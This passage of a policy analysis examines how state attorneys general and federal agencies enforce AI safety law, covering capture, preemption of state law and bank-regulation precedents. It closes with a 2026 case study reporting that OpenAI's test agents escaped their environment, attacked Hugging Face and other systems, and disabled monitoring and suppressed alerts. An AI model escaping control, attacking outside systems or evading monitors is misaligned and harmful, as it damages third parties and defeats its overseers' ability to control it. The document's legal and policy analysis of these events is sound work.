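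A company can support attorneys general without choosing a candidate by donating to the Republican and Democratic attorneys general associations, which spend money on races around the country. Center for Political Accountability's *Courting Risk* (2024) tracks these donations. Companies under investigation may legally donate to the associations and get private meetings with attorneys general in return, according to a CBS News report carried by 5NEWS, an Arkansas television station. One gift can therefore reach many offices, which makes their decisions less independent than assumed for the 0.2% in the table.

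Outside lawyers usually push attorneys general to sue. Election Law Blog's *The latest from Eric Lipton/NYT on state AGs* quotes Lipton's account of how private firms bring attorneys general possible cases, pay most of the costs and typically keep 20% of the money recovered. Those firms also donate to attorneys general, often just before or after they sign a contract. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank hostile to the trial bar, describes this as an exchange of fees for campaign money in *Trial Lawyers, Inc* (2011).

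An outside law firm on a 20% fee would earn $10 million from a $50 million settlement with an AI developer, but nothing from a court order that made the developer isolate its models during tests. That may be why the 2014 cases run by outside lawyers so rarely restricted a company's conduct. Money also influences states. *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States* reports that attorneys general tend to follow their voters' ideology when deciding which antitrust cases to join, but that they also consider the size of the possible settlement.

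The effect of ambition for higher office is harder to predict. An attorney general who plans to run for governor needs both donors and popular cases, and in 2026 suing technology companies was popular. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding the industry to account (*The AI Election*, 2026). The popularity of these suits makes an ambitious attorney general less likely to drop a good case against an AI developer, but also more likely to bring a bad one.

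### AI money in state politics

The AI industry's political money in 2026 went largely to candidates for Congress and state legislatures. It is unclear how much reached attorney general races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and investors funded one network, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, supports tighter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

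The two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, in the New York Assembly. State legislators elsewhere have probably noticed that sponsoring such a law can draw heavy spending if they run for Congress.

Meta created a super PAC to support friendly state lawmakers, complaining of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" (Quartz). A Meta-backed group spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, where Meta owns data center campuses, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In California, technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the contributions to outside groups active in legislative races, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). Meta later took back $25 million of the $65 million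 it had set aside for the midterms (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*).

This spending had less effect on elections than one might expect. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that technology-funded groups in California won mostly by backing Democrats in safe districts. In a contested Assembly race, a group funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million on the losing side. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive federal races called, although crypto groups spent by far the most, including more than $64 million in Ohio.

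A company can weaken an attorney general by influencing legislators, who set the penalties and the office's budget. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90%. Whatever the reason, the cut limits what the attorney general can win there, but it has no effect on Illinois or California. If all the states enforced a single federal statute, a weak penalty clause would limit every one of them.

A home state also has financial reasons to go easy on its AI companies. Income tax is California's largest source of general revenue, and the top 1% of earners usually pay 40% to 50% of it, much of it on gains from shares. If OpenAI went public, its employees' and investors' gains could bring the state a large sum in taxes. An order halting OpenAI's new models would put some of that money at risk. The headquarters clause in Bonta's 2025 agreement with OpenAI suggests that his office already had such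 concerns.

So far California hasn't behaved like a captured state. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, and Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) notes that new funding has strengthened enforcement, particularly in California and New York. But bank supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak, and California's AI companies have been growing. A slump that threatened thousands of jobs at a developer the state was investigating would be a better test.

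Illinois has no leading frontier developer to protect, so it may be harder to capture on AI safety, but it also has less reason to worry about the costs of its demands, a problem Posner warned about.

### Capture of the federal enforcer

If Congress chose a single national enforcer, companies could concentrate their efforts to influence enforcement on one administration. Steel notes in *Lobbying Against Enforcement* that systematic evidence on whether companies use political spending to avoid federal enforcement is limited, but some studies of securities law suggest that political influence helps. Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, found that regulators were 38% less likely to detect fraud at companies that lobbied, and that those companies' frauds stayed hidden 117 days longer. Correia (2014), in *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement*, found that companies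 with long-standing political connections were less likely to face SEC action and paid smaller penalties when they did. Both studies look at ordinary companies over many years, and companies that lobby may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

AI companies have close ties to the current administration. According to Tech Oversight, technology companies gave seven-figure sums to President Trump's inauguration and provided most of the money for his $300 million White House ballroom, and the administration later dropped investigations into them. This sequence doesn't prove that the administration dropped the investigations in exchange for the money.

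Other ties are on the public record. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the main pro-Trump super PAC in 2025. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then worked in the White House for several months. Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his AI adviser, and the White House gave Sacks ethics waivers covering his investments.

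The clearest change in federal AI enforcement involved a much smaller company, Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr from offering a service that generated customer reviews. In December 2025 it canceled the order, citing the president's AI Action Plan, which had told it to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. The commission's Republicans had opposed the order from the start because the tool had lawful uses, so the reversal may reflect only an honest disagreement. Trump had removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, leaving nobody inside the commission to defend the order.

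The administration has put pressure on some AI companies. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about companion chatbots. The export-control order of June 2026 restricted access to Anthropic's models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an order aimed at one company reflected a real security concern or favoritism toward its rivals. Favoritism would be easier to spot if a second enforcer reached its own view of the same model.

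Federal officials also face a version of the home-state problem. They were the tougher supervisors in the bank study, but the banks in that rotation were mostly small. CSBS pointed out that federal regulators had never taken formal enforcement action against the largest banks that needed taxpayer help in the financial crisis, or classed any of them as a problem. The leading AI developers are more like those banks than like small-town lenders. The administration counts on them for economic growth and competition with China, and an official could spare them out of conviction, without any donation or promise of a job.

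Capture matters most for proposals such as the MONITOR Act, which would make a model's release depend on federal approval. A regulator who favored the developer could approve a dangerous model. A state could still go to court under its own law, but if it first learned of the model from the federal approval, the model might already be in use.

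## Preemption disputes, and what followed when states were shut out

Federal officials who favor an industry can drop their own cases and try to stop states from bringing any. A federal bank regulator tried to stop the states in 2004, and economists later measured how the banks responded.

Federal law can shut a state out by displacing its rules, or by leaving them in place and taking away the state's power to enforce them. The children's privacy law replaced state rules but gave the states a federal one to enforce. New York's fair-lending law applied to national banks, but from 2004 to 2009 the federal regulator maintained that the state couldn't enforce it against them.

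### The bank regulator's two rules

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, charters and supervises national banks, which fund it through fees. Banks can choose a state charter instead, so the OCC has a financial reason to keep the national charter attractive.

North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory lending in 1999, and by the start of 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had strong laws of this kind. These laws restricted loan terms that tend to trap borrowers, such as heavy penalties for repaying early, and some required lenders to check that a borrower could afford the loan. A 1994 federal law covered similar ground, but its thresholds were so high that it reached only about 1% of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit).

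In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries. In January 2004 it extended that approach nationwide with two rules. One of them, the preemption rule, displaced state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's lending, including limits on interest rates, repayment schedules and the size of a loan relative to the home's value. Ordinary state contract, tort, criminal, zoning and tax laws still applied.

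Since the 1860s, federal law has reserved "visitorial powers" over national banks, meaning the power to inspect and supervise them, mostly to federal officials. In the companion rule, the OCC interpreted the phrase to include lawsuits. Under that reading, state officials could not demand a national bank's records or sue it, even for breaking a state law that the preemption rule had left in force.

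### From *Watters* to *Cantero*

Michigan required mortgage companies to register with the state and let it inspect their records. Its law also let the state's commissioner, Linda Watters, act on a borrower's complaint if the federal regulator wasn't pursuing it adequately, which is the kind of backup that supporters of several enforcers want. Wachovia Mortgage, a subsidiary of a national bank, gave up its registration in 2003 and sued when Watters told it to stop lending in the state. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 for the company. The majority held that a subsidiary doing a national bank's mortgage business was exempt from state licensing and inspection to the same extent as the bank itself.

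In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for lending records because public data suggested that they charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more. The OCC and a bankers' association sued to stop him. They argued that the state couldn't enforce its ban on discriminatory lending against the banks, but nobody in the case argued that federal law had displaced the ban itself.

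By the time the Supreme Court decided *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), Andrew Cuomo had succeeded Spitzer as New York attorney general. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the 5–4 majority that inspecting a bank is a supervisor's job, but any state may sue a bank for breaking the law. He wrote that the OCC's reading would let states keep their laws but not enforce them against national banks.

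Cuomo's victory was partial, because the Court also ruled that he could not issue his own subpoenas to national banks. He had to sue first and then request documents under a judge's supervision. A similar rule for AI would badly weaken state enforcement. Public lending data gave Spitzer reason to suspect discrimination before he had seen any internal records, but a state investigating a skipped safety test would often have no facts to put in a complaint.

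Congress sided with the states in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 1042 lets states enforce federal consumer finance law. The act also wrote the *Cuomo* ruling into the statute and reversed *Watters*, so banks' subsidiaries again had to obey state law. It made preempting state law harder, too. A state consumer finance law is now preempted mainly if it discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, a test from a 1996 Supreme Court case about banks selling insurance. The OCC must apply that test to each state law separately.

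*Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024) showed how little certainty the test provides. New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on the money that borrowers set aside for taxes and insurance, and Bank of America paid none. An appeals court ruled for the bank, reasoning that the law tried to control a federal power. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside without deciding who was right. It told judges to compare each state law with those in its earlier cases and assess how much the law interferes with a bank's federal powers.

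| Step | State rules for national banks | State power to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| OCC rules (2004) | Most limits on loan terms displaced | No inspections and no lawsuits |
| *Watters* (2007) | Licensing and reporting rules for banks' mortgage subsidiaries displaced | No inspections of those subsidiaries |
| *Cuomo* (2009) | No change | Lawsuits allowed under surviving state laws, but no subpoenas outside a lawsuit |
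| Dodd-Frank (2010) | Consumer laws survive unless they interfere significantly; subsidiaries must obey state law | Right to sue written into statute; power to enforce the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulations added |
| *Cantero* (2024) | Judges weigh each law against past cases | No change |

### What the banks did with their freedom

The 2004 preemption rule exempted some lenders from state law but not their competitors, so comparing the two groups is about as close to an experiment as is available on this subject.

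*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) compared national banks and their subsidiaries with independent mortgage companies, which have no bank charter and still had to obey state laws. It also compared states that had strong anti-predatory-lending laws with states that didn't, because the preemption rule could exempt national banks from such laws only where they existed. The final sample held about 1.1 million nonprime mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. The study measured whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and almost a quarter did.

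The clearest result concerned fixed-rate refinancing loans. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in states without them, after allowing for credit scores, house prices and unemployment. After the rule, they were only 14% lower, so the odds in strong-law states had risen by about a third relative to the other states. Some of that rise was unrelated to preemption, because loans from the independent companies also worsened in strong-law states. After subtracting the independents' increase, which must have been about 10%, Ding and colleagues attributed a 20% rise in the odds of default to the rule.

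The banks' lending changed in the same direction. In that market, the odds that a national bank's loan had risky features had been about a third as high in strong-law states as elsewhere. By 2005 and 2006 they were half as high. That ratio had risen by roughly 50%, compared with 18% for the independents.

The study's other results were weaker. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the estimated effect on default was close to zero, and for home purchases the national banks did no worse than the independents. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because most state laws were weaker on home purchases, so the rule exempted the banks from less. That is plausible, though they offered the explanation after seeing the result. National banks' loans also defaulted less often than the independents' both before and after the rule.

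Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, studied the same rule using close to 7 million loans, 3.6 million of them in states with strong laws. They compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so that a local housing boom would affect both groups alike. After the rule, national banks in those states became about 14 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include a penalty for early repayment. Roughly 30% of all loans had one at the time. These banks also made more loans with terms that state law would have forbidden, and their borrowers' credit scores fell by about 40 points relative to those of other lenders' borrowers.

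Some of these effects shrank when Di Maggio and colleagues added states without strong laws as a comparison. The drop in credit scores, for example, was then about 10 points. But national banks did not increase their interest-only loans, which the state laws had never prohibited, and this makes it easier to believe that the rule was responsible for the other changes.

Di Maggio and colleagues also found that the change spread to lenders who were still bound by state law. In counties where national banks had a large market share, their competitors offered more adjustable-rate and interest-only loans, which state law still allowed, and the competitors' loans became 3.5% more likely to default. This didn't happen where national banks had a small market share. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), adds that competitors attracted borrowers to the riskier loans with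 low introductory rates.

*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016), a related paper by two of the same economists, suggests why a regulator might have missed the danger. It estimates that the rule increased annual lending by 11% from 2004 to 2006, and that the extra credit raised house prices and employment and reduced missed payments during the boom. Missed payments rose after the boom ended.

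### Limits of the mortgage evidence

Both studies cover mainly loans that lenders had packaged into private securities, so their findings may not apply to mortgages that banks kept. Ding and colleagues also left out any loan that had ended before December 2006, including the earliest foreclosures. Banks could also choose which group they belonged to. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters in 2004, and other national banks bought independent mortgage companies. Di Maggio and colleagues handled the two big switches by counting both banks as national from the start.

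Neither study shows that the rule caused the financial crisis. John Dugan, who headed the OCC from 2005 to 2010, argued that most of the worst loans came from lenders his agency didn't supervise. The results are consistent with that, since the independents' loans were riskier. But national banks and other federally exempt lenders increased their share of high-cost loans in the strong-law states from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007, according to Ding and colleagues.

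The most serious limit on what this evidence shows about who should enforce is that the rules and the enforcers changed together. On the same day in February 2004, state lending laws stopped applying to national banks and the OCC's stricter reading of its exclusive powers took effect. A bank that added a harsh repayment penalty in 2005 may have done so because the penalty had become legal or because no state official could sue. The first seems more likely to me for most loans, since lenders rarely need to fear an enforcer when their conduct is lawful.

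Federal supervision also continued. Ding and colleagues note that the OCC still had examinations, nonbinding guidelines and private orders to individual banks, which they describe as less strict and less open than the state laws. The bank-rating study described earlier found federal examiners tougher than state ones, but a state can have lenient examiners and strict laws. The federal examiners in that study also worked for the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, not the OCC, and applied the same rating system as the states.

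*Cuomo* could have provided a cleaner test, because in June 2009 the states regained the power to sue and no rule changed. Researchers could have compared lending discrimination at national banks, which states could now sue again, with discrimination at state banks, which states had always been able to sue. But the mortgage market had already collapsed, and Dodd-Frank changed the rules a year later.

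The mortgage evidence is relevant to proposals to remove state AI rules without a strong federal replacement. It suggests that companies would use their new freedom within a couple of years, and that their competitors might follow. It is much less relevant to a law like the July FRONTIER Act, which would have given states a federal rule to enforce in exchange.

### Trying to preempt AI laws without a statute

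The ten-year ban that the House passed in May 2025 would have left state AI laws on the books but made them unenforceable. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it before July 1, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban.

President Trump turned instead to Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so this one directed several agencies to look for other ways to counter them. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and make states that had them ineligible for money from a federal broadband program. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC)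 to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace state ones, and the FTC to explain when its own ban on deception overrides state law.

The order also asked for legislation. Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order* notes that the recommendation to Congress was to leave alone state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI, a list that did not include catastrophic risk.

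The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. By late June, the department was the only agency to have met its deadline, according to Andy Jung's commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. The FCC couldn't start because its deadline ran from the publication of the Commerce Department's list.

The agencies' weak legal position may have slowed them. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), holding that an agency can displace state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject. The OCC could rely on a nineteenth-century statute that governs national banks in detail, but no comparable statute gives the FCC or the FTC authority over the training of AI models.

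### Legal arguments that need no federal AI law

A company or the federal government can still argue that a state AI law violates the Constitution. The first target was Colorado's law, signed in May 2024, which required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", such as a hiring tool that disadvantages applicants of one race. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law had taken effect. It argued under the First Amendment that the state was making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

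On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case with a different argument, based on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some deliberate discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law (PPC Land, *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*, 2026).

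Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement. State legislators then replaced the law with a narrower one that drops the compulsory bias audits and starts in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal singled out the old law for criticism even after its repeal.

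The lawsuit probably hurried the repeal, but it wasn't the only cause. Governor Jared Polis had signed the law in 2024 with open misgivings, and the legislature had already postponed it once. Because the state gave way so early, the case left other states without a full ruling on whether such a law is constitutional. After the repeal, Weiser could still sue an AI company under Colorado's consumer protection law.

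California defended its law and has had more success so far. In December 2025, xAI sued over AB 2013, the state's law on training-data summaries, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. On March 4, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief there in July supporting transparency laws (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

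That appeal matters more to the frontier laws than the Colorado case does. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities regulation, because the state makes developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risk and doesn't tell them what a model may say. The equal protection argument against Colorado doesn't obviously apply to such a law.

Forced disclosure can still violate the First Amendment. Courts are most likely to allow it when the information is factual and uncontroversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation, because the reports would force the companies to take positions on contested subjects. A developer could make the same objection to describing its view of catastrophic risk. California would answer that SB 53 requires companies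 to describe engineering precautions and lets them redact trade secrets. California's argument seems stronger, but the question is not settled.

In July xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on software that lets users make fake nude images of people, which carries penalties of up to $500,000. The company says it already forbids users from making such images, and objects that the law makes it liable even if it didn't know what a user was doing. The Justice Department filed a statement in August. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law. States can normally go further than federal law unless Congress has set a ceiling. Judge Donovan Frank heard the case on August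 19 and said he would rule soon.

The executive order also told the task force to look for laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts infer that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden national trade far more than the local benefit justifies. The frontier laws treat California developers the same as others, so discrimination would be hard to prove. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* makes the rest of the argument harder, because the Supreme Court refused in that case to strike down a state law merely because it changed how businesses operate elsewhere.

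The order's theory about deception would not apply to the frontier laws either. Under that theory, a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers is forcing the developer to deceive its users, which federal law prohibits. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't regulate a model's answers.

Neither xAI nor the Justice Department appears to have challenged any of those three laws in court so far. Two of the laws take effect in January, and Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, thought the intervention in Colorado could encourage more suits. But suing is a slow way to preempt state laws because, as Jung points out, each lawsuit can attack only one. Jung adds that the Justice Department relied on a private plaintiff in Colorado and would face greater difficulties alone. For example, a company can argue that a state is violating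 the company's right to free speech, but the federal government can't make that argument on its own behalf.

The Justice Department may also become an enforcer against AI companies. In November it formed a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases on AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The department has been helping xAI fight state laws, and under the July FRONTIER Act it would also have decided whether to file the federal suits that freeze state suits.

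### What counts as a "generally applicable" law?

Most proposals to preempt state AI laws, including the June draft and the July FRONTIER Act, exempt generally applicable laws, meaning those that cover every business. This appears to protect the state attorneys general, who have so far mostly relied on such laws in cases against AI companies. In 2025, for instance, Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from a student loan company over lending practices that included AI models, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

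A state can use a general law to make a very specific demand. No unfair practices statute mentions AI agents, but an attorney general could use one to argue that testing agents without isolating them from the internet is unfair, and ask a judge to order isolation. The developer would reply that the state was regulating the development of AI models, which Congress had forbidden.

The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against preemption of state enforcement in other industries. In 1987 the National Association of Attorneys General adopted guidelines for airline fare advertising, and several of its members threatened to enforce them through their states' general consumer protection laws. Congress had barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" air fares, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Court ruled that this ban covered general laws as well as laws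 written for airlines, so the attorneys general could not enforce the fare advertising guidelines.

The Court read the federal ceiling on medical device rules the same way in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. It held that New York's ordinary negligence law added a requirement to the federal ones, even though that law covers every product.

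Ten months later, in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine won the right to sue over advertisements for "light" cigarettes. Federal law barred state requirements "based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising, but the Court held 5 to 4 that the smokers' claim relied on a duty not to deceive, which is not specific to smoking.

An AI statute would have its own wording, and an explicit exception for general laws should help the states more than airline law did. Even so, the cases suggest that some claims would be much less likely to be preempted than others.

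| What the state alleges | Likely result if Congress preempts AI development rules but exempts general laws |
|---|---|
| The developer lied to customers about its safety tests | Survives, because every business has a duty not to deceive |
| The developer's testing was unfair or a public nuisance | Doubtful, because a win would in effect set a rule for AI testing |
| The developer broke the state's frontier law, so its conduct was "unlawful" under an unfair competition law | Fails if Congress has displaced the frontier law |
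| The developer broke a written agreement with the state | Probably survives |

The last row follows *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995). Frequent flyers sued after the airline changed the terms of miles they had already earned. The Court threw out their claims under Illinois's consumer fraud law but let them sue for breach of contract, because that claim only held the airline to its own promise. Claims under California's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI might survive preemption for the same reason. The argument is weaker for a safety framework that a developer merely publishes, since the company has not made the promise to anyone in particular.

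If the courts drew the lines this way, attorneys general could still punish false statements about safety but would lose much of their power to require safety. A cautious developer's lawyers would then advise it to say less about safety, a danger Rose identified in securities law.

The 2025 drafts would have caused even more doubt. In the House version, a requirement under a general law was exempt from the ban only if the state imposed it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions, and a frontier model being tested for its ability to escape has no obvious non-AI equivalent. The compromise that Blackburn abandoned protected consumer protection and child safety laws only if they did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. Almost any successful case against an AI company would have led to a dispute over what that meant.

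Congress could avoid most of these disputes by copying Dodd-Frank's treatment of *Cuomo*. It could write that nothing in the act limits a state attorney general's authority to sue an AI developer under the state's consumer protection or nuisance law. It would also need to decide whether a judge in such a case may order changes to how the developer trains or tests its models, and companies would fight hardest over that provision.

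## One incident, several investigators: OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. By December, the FTC and Delaware were investigating OpenAI, California had sued it, and Florida was asking a court to restrict its new models. Each was using its own law, so this is parallel enforcement. California has asked a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, which is the kind of order companies would most like Congress to rule out.

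This is only one case, and it is less than five months old. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI or from people suing it.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 21 | FTC | Opened an inquiry into AI companies, without announcing it |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Early August | 15 Republican attorneys general | Demanded that OpenAI preserve records and halt some tests |
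| September | California | Announced a formal investigation |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 28 | Florida | Asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI |
| September 30 | FTC | Confirmed its inquiry |
| September 30 | California | Served a subpoena on OpenAI |
| October 1 | OpenAI | Ended the training pause |
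| October 14 | FTC | Sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November 16 | California | Sued OpenAI |
| November 16 | OpenAI | Announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its testing |

The FTC's inquiry began before the incident. Walker reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) that it started before OpenAI's July 21 announcement, and Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) that it started before the break-in. When the agency confirmed the inquiry, neither CBS nor ABC connected it to a specific incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

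By mid-October the FTC was also looking at the incidents. It sent demands of more than 50 pages each, seeking documents about security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The agency also plans to make AI executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also linked the demands to the incidents.

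The FTC is also expected to scrutinize METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic later hired METR to review Anthropic's own incidents (Deutscher 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). Investigating METR could be useful if it was too lenient with its clients, but it could also make outside evaluators more reluctant to take this work.

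A White House task force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, told the industry in early October to report and fix incidents immediately. Curi describes this as a mandate but mentions no penalty for ignoring it. METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, CyberScoop reports.

### What California alleges

The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. The office says that when OpenAI experiments on new models, it deliberately leaves out or removes some of the protections that its public models have. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the break-in from Hugging Face days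 later.

The state says that around 1,200 agents were on a shared message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They took some 17,600 hostile actions over roughly two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy.

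California uses these facts to argue that OpenAI's business practices violated the unfair competition law, partly because the company misled customers and the public about how carefully it ran its tests. It also argues that the testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. The nuisance claim is more ambitious because it could succeed even if OpenAI had made no promises to anyone. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, thinks this is the first time a state has used nuisance law over the behavior of AI agents in internal testing.

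Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office describes attacks on databases of widely used code, on foreign government databases holding health information, and on OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained administrator-level access.

It isn't clear how many of these incidents the public already knew about. Mills reports that OpenAI had disclosed none of them, which can't be right, since the company itself announced the Hugging Face attack. According to Deutscher, it also disclosed in September that agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites at least 53 times. Comparing the two numbers depends on whether those postings count as one loss of control or 53.

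Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office the full list of incidents. He sued 47 days after serving the subpoena, alleging that the company had "failed to substantially comply". The lawsuit gives him another way to get the documents, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other and a judge can punish a refusal. The Supreme Court forced New York to take this route with national banks in *Cuomo*. California could have asked a judge to enforce its subpoena, but a lawsuit also lets it seek remedies.

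California is seeking an injunction, abatement and civil penalties. It also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) presents changing OpenAI's business practices as the main aim.

The penalties could be very small or very large, depending on what counts as a violation. The unfair competition law's maximum of $2,500 per violation applies to each defendant separately, and California has named two, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business.

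| What the judge counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each alleged loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each hostile action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each misleading message to a customer | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

The first figure would be trivial for OpenAI. The second would require the judge to treat every step an agent took as a separate business practice, which seems hard to justify. The third has some support in the Johnson & Johnson case, though the state would have to show which messages were misleading and how many there were.

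### Why California's frontier law did little

SB 53 was in force in July, but state officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The reason seems to be the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. An ordinary data breach will rarely meet either test, even if its cause is alarming.

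The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. That seems closer to the statute's wording than the attack on Hugging Face does, but California would still have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

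Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Newsom for the gap. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made developers report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophic harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in didn't raise that risk, but it would have had a much harder time than under SB 53.

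The reporting threshold doesn't apply to the rest of SB 53, including a large developer's duty to follow its own safety framework. The alleged lack of monitoring looks like a breach of that duty. OpenAI could reply that SB 53 concerns frameworks for catastrophic risk, and that the monitoring promise, or the breach of it, didn't involve that kind of risk.

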